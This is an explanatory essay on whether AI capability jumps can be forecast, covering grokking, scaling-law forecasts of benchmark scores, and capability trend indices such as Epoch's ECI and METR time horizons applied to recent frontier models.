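Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy quickly reached 100 percent, but test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100 percent. Test loss, a continuous metric, also stayed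 high before falling sharply, so using it instead of accuracy would not have smoothed out the change.

The researchers examined the trained network's weights and worked out how it did the sums. It represents each number as a rotation, like the hand of a clock with 113 hours, and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. It does this at five frequencies, like hands moving at different speeds, and outputs the answer on which they agree.

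Once they knew the five key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how far the rotation method had developed at earlier checkpoints. They calculated a restricted loss by removing all frequencies except those five, which shows how well the method would do by itself. They calculated an excluded loss by removing only those five, which shows how much the network depends on them. Both losses changed continuously well before the test accuracy rose.

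These measures showed three stages. The network first memorised the training answers, then gradually built the rotation method while still relying on the memorised answers. Finally, weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights, removed those answers. Test accuracy jumped in this last stage, after the network had learned the general method.

Language models don't usually train repeatedly on a few thousand examples, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining. But *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that saw each example only once and still built up useful internal features slowly before suddenly mastering the task.

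### From one run to models of different sizes

All these transitions happen during training, whereas the dispute over emergent abilities is mostly about finished models of different sizes. A jump in scores plotted against training steps need not appear when scores are plotted against model size, and vice versa. Suppose four models, ordered from smallest to largest, would abruptly learn a skill at steps 60,000, 52,000, 48,000 and 40,000. If training stops at step 50,000, the two smaller models lack the skill and the two larger ones have it, so the scores jump with size. If training continues to step 100,000, all four have it and size makes no difference.

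A single run may still show the order in which larger models will learn skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) proposes that skills emerge in a consistent order across models, with simpler skills coming before the ones that build on them. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss get similar scores, which also supports this idea.

But we can't tell from the order how large a model has to be. Longer training did not help Gu and colleagues' small models learn the invented biographies, and someone watching only one of those runs could not have known that a larger model could learn them from the same text. Differences between seeds add to the uncertainty.

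Internal measures could in principle give warning of an ability before any test score changes, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that nearly all the evidence for this is retrospective. Nanda and colleagues could track the rotation method through training only because they had already found it in the finished network. When no existing model has an ability, researchers have no finished network to examine, so they would have to choose the measure in advance and test whether it predicts what the next model can do.

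## Forecasting benchmark scores from smoother measures

If a jump in scores comes only from the metric, a researcher who measures the underlying smooth quantity should be able to predict the jump. This is a harder test than fitting a smooth curve to existing results, because a forecaster has to choose the metric, the axis and the type of curve before seeing the large model's score, and so can't pick the ones that make the points line up. Most of the evidence comes from backtests, in which researchers train models of all sizes, fit a curve to the small ones and check it against the large ones. A backtest is weaker evidence than a true forecast, because researchers can try several methods and emphasise the one that worked.

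### Prediction in two stages

Forecasters usually predict a smooth measure from training compute, then predict the benchmark score from that measure. They first fit a power law to the loss of small models, either on general text or on the benchmark's correct answers, and extend it to the compute planned for the large model. They then fit a curve, usually S-shaped, that converts loss into accuracy.

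*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes two well-known precedents. For GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI forecast results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with about a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI fitted a power law directly to the average logarithm of the pass rate. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta forecast accuracy on multiple-choice tests in two stages. It predicted the loss on correct answers from compute, then converted that loss into accuracy. Berti and colleagues add that OpenAI did not fully disclose its method.

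The average logarithm of a model's pass rates on individual problems is smoother than its average pass rate, but two models with the same average logarithm can have different average pass rates. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has nearly the same average logarithm as one that solves them 90 and 28 percent of the time, but their average pass rates are 50 and 59 percent.

The second stage can also magnify errors from the first. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test is 25 + 75/(1 + e^(10(L − 1))) percent, where L is the loss on the correct answers. At a loss of 1, accuracy is 62.5 percent, and a loss forecast that is 0.05 too low makes the predicted accuracy about 9 points too high. At a loss of 1.5, the same error raises it by less than half a point.

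The flat part of the curve causes a more serious problem. If the curve were centred on a loss of 0.9 instead of 1, accuracy at a loss of 1.5 would be 25.2 percent instead of 25.5, a difference too small for any ordinary test to detect. At a loss of 1, though, accuracy would be 45 percent instead of 62.5. A forecaster who has only small models scoring near chance could therefore predict the large model's loss perfectly and still not know its score. The threshold in Du and colleagues' exam results has the same drawback, since they could locate it only because some of their models had passed it.

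### Sampling until the model succeeds

One way to get information from the flat part is to measure very low success rates directly. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that smoother metrics reveal too little about exact match, the score people want to predict. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, until it has given r correct answers. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. A model whose first correct answer comes on attempt 20,000 gets a rate of 0.00005 instead of zero.

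They usually set r to 1 or 2 to save compute, and stop after about 100,000 attempts. Such small values of r make the estimates crude. With r = 1, a lucky first attempt counts as a 100 percent success rate, and a question with a true rate of 1 percent gets an average estimate of about 4.7 percent. The error matters less when the forecast and the result both use the same estimate.

They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and general text. They forecast scores with the formula success rate = e^(−cN^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. The same formula converts a power law for the loss into an exact-match score. They fitted it to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the scores of the largest, first from the average success rate and then question by question.

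| Test and training data | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05 percent comes from its best forecast. On Emoji Movie, a well-known example of an emergent ability, the question-by-question forecast was 19 percent too high. The target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model in the fit and used about 2.6 times the compute. It failed more than 94 percent of the time on every test. Even so, the forecasts for Date Understanding and Emoji Movie came reasonably close to the true rates, whereas an ordinary test would have shown scores close to zero.

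Hu, Liu and colleagues then tried eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rates rose smoothly but increasingly faster than the formula predicted. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so they could not classify the curves.

A long chain of reasoning steps can't explain this acceleration. The researchers prove that if each step follows the formula, progress on the whole chain slows relative to it, because the steps that improve most slowly eventually determine the overall rate. They suggest instead that a model contains several circuits, or internal methods, for the same task, and that the best one determines its success. If small models succeed only through a crude method, their success rates contain no information about a better method that larger models use.

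A curve with two such methods fitted the five tasks better, but it has more adjustable parameters, and each task had only 20 questions. Hu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted these curves after seeing the results, so the curves were not forecasts. Finer measurement showed that the abilities grew without a break, but didn't make them predictable. PassUntil is also unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, where repeated guessing soon produces a correct answer.

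### How often tasks follow a regular trend

Gadre and colleagues reported in 2024 that loss predicts performance well when performance is averaged over many tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from that study one at a time. On 18 of them, or 39 percent, accuracy improved smoothly and followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss.

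They sorted the other 28 tasks into five patterns:

- inverse, where scores fell as the loss improved
- nonmonotonic, where scores changed direction
- noisy, where scores improved but with a lot of scatter
- trendless, where scores had no clear relationship to the loss
- breakthrough, where scores followed an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its early part

The 39 percent is the share of tasks whose curves look regular once the results are in, not the success rate of forecasts. A straight line that fits existing results well could still mispredict the next model's score, and a forecaster might predict the rest of an S-shaped curve after seeing the start of its climb.

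How the models compared also depended on the text used to measure the loss. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same trend when the loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with one validation text and the C4 models with the other. Changing the text changed only the losses on the horizontal axis, not the models or their scores.

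Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in one group's results but rose and fell in the other's, where the questions had fewer answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some tasks may therefore look unpredictable because of how researchers tested them. The three researchers limit their conclusion to current practice and think better techniques might improve forecasts.

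### The probability of wrong options

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues identified a further problem with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They traced each step of the score calculation on twelve benchmarks and five model families. The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. The next step divides this by the total probability of the listed options. Finally, the option with the highest probability becomes the model's answer.

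On ARC-Challenge, a science exam, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute across the models in a family for about 90 percent of questions. That share fell to about 40 percent when the correct answer's probability was divided by the total probability of the listed options. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, and converting it to accuracy weakened the correlations further.

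A model can give the right answer more probability than before and still start getting the question wrong. In an invented example, a question asks for the capital of Australia, and the options are Canberra, Sydney, Toronto and Nairobi.

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Toronto and Nairobi, each | Loss on Canberra | Canberra's share of the four | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 3.9 | 50% | 1 |
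| Medium | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2.8 | 50% | 1 |
| Large | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 40% | 0 |

The probability of Canberra rises tenfold, and the loss falls steadily. But the large model has learned that Sydney is a famous Australian city without learning that it isn't the capital, so its answer is now wrong. The Brier score gets worse too, from 0.34 to 0.43 to 0.67, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The same score had smoothed LaMDA's curves, so a metric can evidently smooth a curve without making it easier to predict.

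In the real results, the probabilities of the right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased. But among questions where the right answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, though they don't know whether this would work.

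They also argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out when averaged over a test, because accuracy depends on which wrong options gain probability on which questions. This is a good reason not to calculate accuracy from the average probability of the right answer, but overall accuracy could still follow a regular trend.

### Forecasting accuracy directly

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple found such trends on twelve benchmarks by leaving out the intermediate measure. They fitted −ln Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and a perfect result scored 1.

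Their experiments included models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to the smaller training runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method. They attribute the difference to the second stage, which magnifies errors in the predicted loss when it converts that loss into accuracy.

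A good fit to the smaller runs did not guarantee a good forecast for the larger ones. On ARC-Challenge, a two-stage curve fitted the smaller runs better than one of the direct curves did, but predicted the larger runs less accurately. The direct method also had failures, with an error of 5.6 points on the mathematics problems in GSM8K.

This result suggests that a smoother measure isn't always necessary. The direct method only rescales the benchmark score, and its formula is the same one that produces a flat stretch followed by a steep rise on an ordinary axis. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy, so they were predicting how a climb would continue after it had begun. Models they trained on web text alone stayed at chance on code and mathematics, so there was no trend to extend.

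### More detail than an average loss

Forecasters may also lose information by averaging the loss over a whole text. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks from a model's scores so far and its probabilities on 256,000 separate tokens. Given the scores from the first 20 percent of a training run, the network predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points.

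For comparison, they fitted S-shaped curves from average loss to accuracy and gave these curves the true future loss, which removed any error from the first stage. The error was still 3.56 points. A version of their network that used only past scores, without loss, also beat the curves on nine of ten standard benchmarks. That comparison favours the networks, though, because they saw early scores from the run they were predicting, while the curves came entirely from other runs. Replacing token-level probabilities with averages in the same kind of network is a fairer test of the value of token-level detail, and it made the forecasts worse.

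Loss on general text also includes many tokens that have nothing to do with the task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel and three colleagues replaced this loss with measures taken from worked solutions to the task itself. They gave each model solutions written by a person or a stronger model and recorded how well it predicted each token. A model that couldn't find the solution alone may still give a high probability to the next step. The researchers combined ten statistics, such as how often the solution's next token is among the model's top five guesses, with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 candidate measures.

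They tested this on one training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model. For each of ten benchmarks, they fitted accuracy to a selected proxy using checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps, then predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from compute.

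The proxy was the best predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, the compute-based forecast was almost exactly right, while the proxy-based forecast was off by 0.069. From their description, Patel and colleagues also appear to have used the proxy's actual value at the final checkpoint, which a real forecaster would have to predict. In a separate experiment they did predict proxy values with small errors, but only across a roughly fourfold increase in compute. Everything came from a single run, so the results are not evidence on whether small models can be used to predict large ones, which Patel and colleagues list as an open question.

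### Equal loss on the same training data

Loss is more useful for comparing models than for forecasting their scores. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pretraining data and loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture, training settings or tokenizer. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues checked this on two transformer designs, the scores of both followed a single trend against loss on several easy benchmarks.

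This helps explain why Du and colleagues found a close link between loss and scores while Lourie, Hu and Cho found many irregular relationships. Du and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, whereas the HellaSwag and CoQA comparisons, whose results changed with the validation text, used models trained on different data. But the earlier experiments on random seeds, and on models that use only some of their parameters for each token, found exceptions to the rule even when the data were fixed.

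Where the rule does hold, a developer can choose between two designs without predicting any benchmark score. The design that needs less compute to reach a given loss should also need less to reach the corresponding abilities. But the developer still won't know which abilities come with that loss, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues acknowledge that these may be hard to predict.

They also found that forecasting the loss itself can be difficult. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried different combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size. They saw no scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations per size, but with 256 they found one that accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million parameters. When they extended such laws much further, separate samples of training runs gave very different forecasts, because small models provide little information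 about where the loss will level off.

### Finding a threshold from below

None of these methods can locate a threshold when every available model scores at chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) tries to do so by finetuning the models, which means training them further on examples of a task. Finetuning can bring out an ability in models that are too weak to show it when they get only a few examples in a prompt.

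Snell and colleagues finetune models on different amounts of task data. For each amount, they describe performance with a curve that stays flat until pretraining loss falls to a certain point and then rises linearly. They fit a formula for how this point changes with the amount of data, then extrapolate it to the few examples that would fit in a prompt.

Suppose models finetuned on 10,000 examples start to improve at a loss of 2.6, those finetuned on 1,000 at 2.5, and those finetuned on 100 at 2.4. If the pattern continues, a model with ten examples in its prompt should start to improve at about 2.3. A forecaster could make this prediction even if no existing model had a loss below 2.35. Ordinary scores from the same models would all be at chance, so they couldn't support any estimate.

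The method works only if finetuning and prompting draw on the same ability, which may not always be true. When Zhao and colleagues trained partly reset models on exam questions, many of the differences between models came from whether they had learned the answer format. A formula fitted to such results might predict when models learn the format instead of when they learn the skill. Differences between random seeds could also make it harder to tell when improvement begins.

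To test for a dangerous skill by finetuning, a developer would need suitable training examples and would have to create models that have the skill. If a small model learned the skill from a few hundred examples, that would be direct evidence that a model of that size can acquire it, even if it had scored zero before finetuning. If finetuning failed, a larger model might still succeed.

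## What the records of leading models show from 2023 to 2026

The forecasting experiments usually used a series of models that one team had trained in a similar way. Developers of the leading commercial models, by contrast, change the data, design and training methods between releases and seldom disclose how large the models are. People who track these models therefore plot scores against release dates and ask whether progress has been steady, has sped up or has jumped. Their answers depend on the metric and on which models they use to draw the trend.

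No single test covers the whole period, because new models soon answer nearly every question correctly. OpenAI's GPT-2 could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write complex programs in 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no benchmark ranged from questions easy enough for GPT-2 to questions hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two measures deal with this by putting many tests on a common scale.

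### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which turns a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A program searches for the values that best reproduce the models' actual results. Statisticians call the assumed curve a link function, because it converts the gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks.

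Suppose a weak model scores 50 percent on an easy test and a strong model scores 50 percent on a hard one. A middling model scores 90 percent on the easy test and 10 percent on the hard one. If a is 1 for both tests, a score of 50 percent means ability equals difficulty, 90 percent means ability is 2.2 above difficulty, and 10 percent means it is 2.2 below. The middling model is therefore 2.2 above the weak model and 2.2 below the strong one, so the weak and strong models are 4.4 apart, although they never took the same test.

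Epoch sets this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but equal gaps in points do not necessarily mean equal gaps in ability. Scores also change when Epoch refits the index. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 144.9 in Epoch's analysis of models up to December 2025 and 146.4 in its later list. At their recent pace, the leading models take more than a month to gain 1.5 points, the difference between these scores.

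### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Its original study combined three sets of tasks. One had 66 software tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, while in another, experts had eight hours per problem. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of success at each task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve.

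A model can set a record on its 50 percent horizon while its 80 percent horizon barely improves on that of older models. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, the longest METR had recorded. Its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, so someone who needs reliable work would have seen little progress. If its success rate follows the usual logistic curve on a logarithmic time axis, the model would succeed 90 percent of the time only on tasks of about 7 minutes.

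The choice of tasks also affects how much growth is measured. In January 2026, METR removed some flawed tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the old set, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 one of 137 minutes, about 26 times as long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the same two models at 3.5 and 214 minutes, a ratio of 61. METR later corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, too little to explain the difference.

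After the update, *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If growth does slow, extending the recent trend line would overestimate the horizons of later models, even if the line describes past models correctly.

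### Four metrics and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch tested whether progress had sped up on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizon, the index of mathematical ability, and an index based on WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models write code to solve problems, with five attempts each and no external tools.

Epoch fitted eight types of curve to each metric. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Others had a bend, rose as a power of time or grew exponentially. Epoch compared them in a backtest, fitting each curve to the data up to a certain date and checking its predictions for the next six months. It then added the next observation and repeated the test.

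Three of the four metrics gave strong evidence that progress had sped up. Two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher, and their line rose two to three times as fast. Epoch warns that the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that happened within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer.

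This result depends partly on the scale. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so its straight line represents exponential growth in hours. A plot of the hours themselves would show acceleration even if the logarithm rose at a constant rate. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well on individual metrics, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate.

Like other backtests, this was easier than a real forecast. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have fitted a line to reasoning models, because OpenAI did not release the first ones until September.

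The WeirdML V2 index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working with as few attempts as WeirdML V2 allows and without tools. But the index has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a real change. The other three metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, which are easy targets for reinforcement learning because software can check the answers automatically. Epoch therefore cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

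### A kink in April or a jump in September

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the change in the ECI's trend to April 2024. It used the 17 models that set a new record, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch fitted two straight lines that had to meet, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the meeting point. In the best fit, progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024, which Epoch describes as an acceleration of 90 percent. Using the same method, Epoch found a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

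With only seventeen points, the estimates are imprecise. When Epoch repeatedly resampled the data, the middle 90 percent of estimates ranged from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the change, and from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old rate for the new one. The bent line still did better than a single straight line in 80 to 90 percent of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra parameters. Epoch did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve in that analysis.

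Epoch says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but the first of them came out in September 2024, after the entire range of dates for the break. The mismatch may arise because the method requires the lines before and after the break to meet. According to Epoch's later figures, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If the best score had risen by 6 points a year until mid-September 2024, jumped by 3.5 points, and then risen by 14 points a year, the second line, extended backwards, would meet the first about five months earlier, in April. The method could therefore date the break to April even if the scores had jumped in September.

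The scores are consistent with a jump of that size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September. But non-reasoning models had also begun to improve faster. Their best score rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months to April 2024, then by 6.7 points in the next six and a half months. Something may therefore have changed before reasoning models arrived, and the record has too few models to distinguish this from a jump due to reasoning models.

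### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of trend line

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, mainly because of its skill at attacking computer systems. Analysts disagreed about whether it was a jump. Many of them measured this in months ahead of trend:

months ahead = 12 × (score − value of the line on that date) / (slope of the line in points per year).

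On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the model scored about 5.8 points above a trend line that rose by 13.6 points a year, which puts it about five months ahead. If the line had risen by 8 points a year, the same gap would have put the model almost nine months ahead.

*How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, calculated Mythos's lead on many public measures. It estimated the model's ECI from published benchmark results because Epoch had not released a score. A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI.

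| Measure | Estimate by | Months ahead | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own index | *How good is Mythos?* | 5 to 7 | none |
| ECI, estimated in three ways | *How good is Mythos?* | 1 to 2 | −1 to 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | *How good is Mythos?* | 3 | none |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | *How good is Mythos?* | 10 | none |
| Cyber tests, pooled | *How good is Mythos?* | 0.75 | up to 2.6 |
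| Cyber version of the ECI | Epoch AI | 7 | 3 to 13 |

Much of the gap between the first two rows arises because Anthropic's line contains only its own models. On Epoch's list, Anthropic's best score before Mythos Preview was 155.0 in February, but OpenAI had reached 158.6 in March. If Mythos Preview scored about 161, it was 6 points above Anthropic's previous best and 2.4 above the previous best from any company. At 14 points a year, those gaps equal about five months and two months of progress. The step was larger for Anthropic partly because it had been behind.

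The combined revenue of several companies can also accelerate simply because the faster-growing ones make up more of the total. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold.

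The writer Ramez Naam also concluded that Mythos Preview was on trend on the general ECI. His conclusion conflicts with Anthropic's chart but relies on the same data. A reader of Todd's newsletter pointed out that Naam had converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale to compare them with models from OpenAI and Google. The two verdicts therefore differ mainly in what they compare the scores with.

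Where the new line starts matters as much as which models it includes. Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up 1.9-fold if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and 4.3-fold if it began with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though the second figure covers only two months. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was only about 1 point above the old line.

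A lead can also look large because the benchmark did not register earlier progress. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had barely risen for almost a year, so the trend line was shallow and Mythos Preview's score of 93.9 percent equated to a ten-month lead. OpenAI had found serious faults in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. *How good is Mythos?* argues that about 84 percent may therefore be the most a model can fairly score, and that Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the faulty problems. The post suggests that the model may have memorised solutions, although Anthropic denies that memorisation mainly explains the improvement.

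The date on the horizontal axis is also uncertain. *How good is Mythos?* dated other models by their general release but Mythos Preview by its announcement, since it had no general release. A lead of 1.6 months would disappear if the right date were seven weeks later. A simpler check is when another model caught up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on the ECI and came out 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced, so the lead in general ability was probably short. This comparison uses only the order of the scores and their dates, so it would be the same on any rescaled version of the index.

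METR's time horizon cannot show whether the model was above the trend. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives an early version of the model at least 16 hours and describes measurements above that length as unreliable with METR's current tasks. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, and tenfold growth a year would have raised that to about 18 hours by April. A result of at least 16 hours therefore fits a model slightly below the trend, on it, or far above it.

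### Two verdicts on cybersecurity

The two cyber estimates in the table, 0.75 and 7 months, differ partly because people tested two versions of the model. According to Epoch AI, some evaluators had an early version that performed about as well as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that progress on its cyber tasks had moved above the earlier trend.

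The tests also changed. *How good is Mythos?* cites CyberGym as the strongest evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent, almost exactly on trend and barely ahead of GPT-5.5 at 81.8 percent. Epoch suspects that models are already near the highest score they can get on CyberGym, partly because some of its problem descriptions are too vague. If so, two models would score about the same even if their abilities differed greatly. Epoch's larger estimate relies heavily on newer, harder tests of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known weakness. For that skill, these tests are better evidence of a jump than CyberGym is against one.

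The evidence on finding unknown weaknesses is less clear, because the number of discoveries depends on spending as well as ability. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than their average for 2025, and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model use to the search, and Epoch notes that earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with that budget. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability.

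Whether progress on the Institute's 32-step test looks sudden depends on the scoring. In the test, The Last Ones, a model must attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert more than ten hours. *How good is Mythos?* discusses results in which Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed all 32. The ability seems sudden when only complete attacks count, but Opus 4.6 had already reached 28 steps in its best attempt, and Mythos Preview was only slightly ahead of the trend in average steps completed.

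The arithmetic that makes exact-match scores rise steeply also applies here. If an attempt ends at the first failed step, and the chance of failing each step falls from 8 to 4 percent, complete attacks rise almost fourfold, from 7 to 27 percent of attempts, while the average number of steps completed rises only from about 11 to 18. Complete attacks are closer to what matters to someone defending a network, but the average number of steps and the best attempt gave forecasters earlier warning.

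Ten attempts are also too few to establish the size of the jump. If two equally capable models made ten attempts each and three of the twenty succeeded, all three successes would come from the same model about one time in five. GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice in ten attempts, which does not show that it was worse than Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also cost a quarter to a fifth as much per token, so it compares better on a chart of steps against cost than on a chart of steps against tokens.

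### One model, two test setups

A score can depend on the software around a model as much as on the model itself. This software, called a harness, passes information to the model, carries out its actions and may help it keep track of what has happened. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's new model on the same day. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with another that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

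The previous best results were 0.5 percent in March and 30.2 percent in July. The gain since July was therefore 32.5 or 69.7 points, depending on the harness, and the model either had more than a third of the benchmark left to solve or had finished it. The foundation uses the standard result to compare the model with others, which makes sense for a trend line because the higher score mixes progress in models with progress in harnesses. The higher score may still be a better guide to what the model can do with OpenAI's own tools.

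### Acceleration inside Anthropic

The most recent evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. The blogger Zvi quotes the main result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

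Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But METR also says the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast.

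Epoch's public scores suggest that part of the speed-up was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as much, to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Over nearly the same two periods, the best score from any company grew by about 15 and then 18 points a year, an increase of only about a fifth. Progress can therefore double at one company without doubling across the industry. These rates depend on which models are used as endpoints, and the score for Fable 5 alone is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction.

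METR's estimate is 1.9 times, up from the 1.7 that Anthropic had previously published, because it also includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October.

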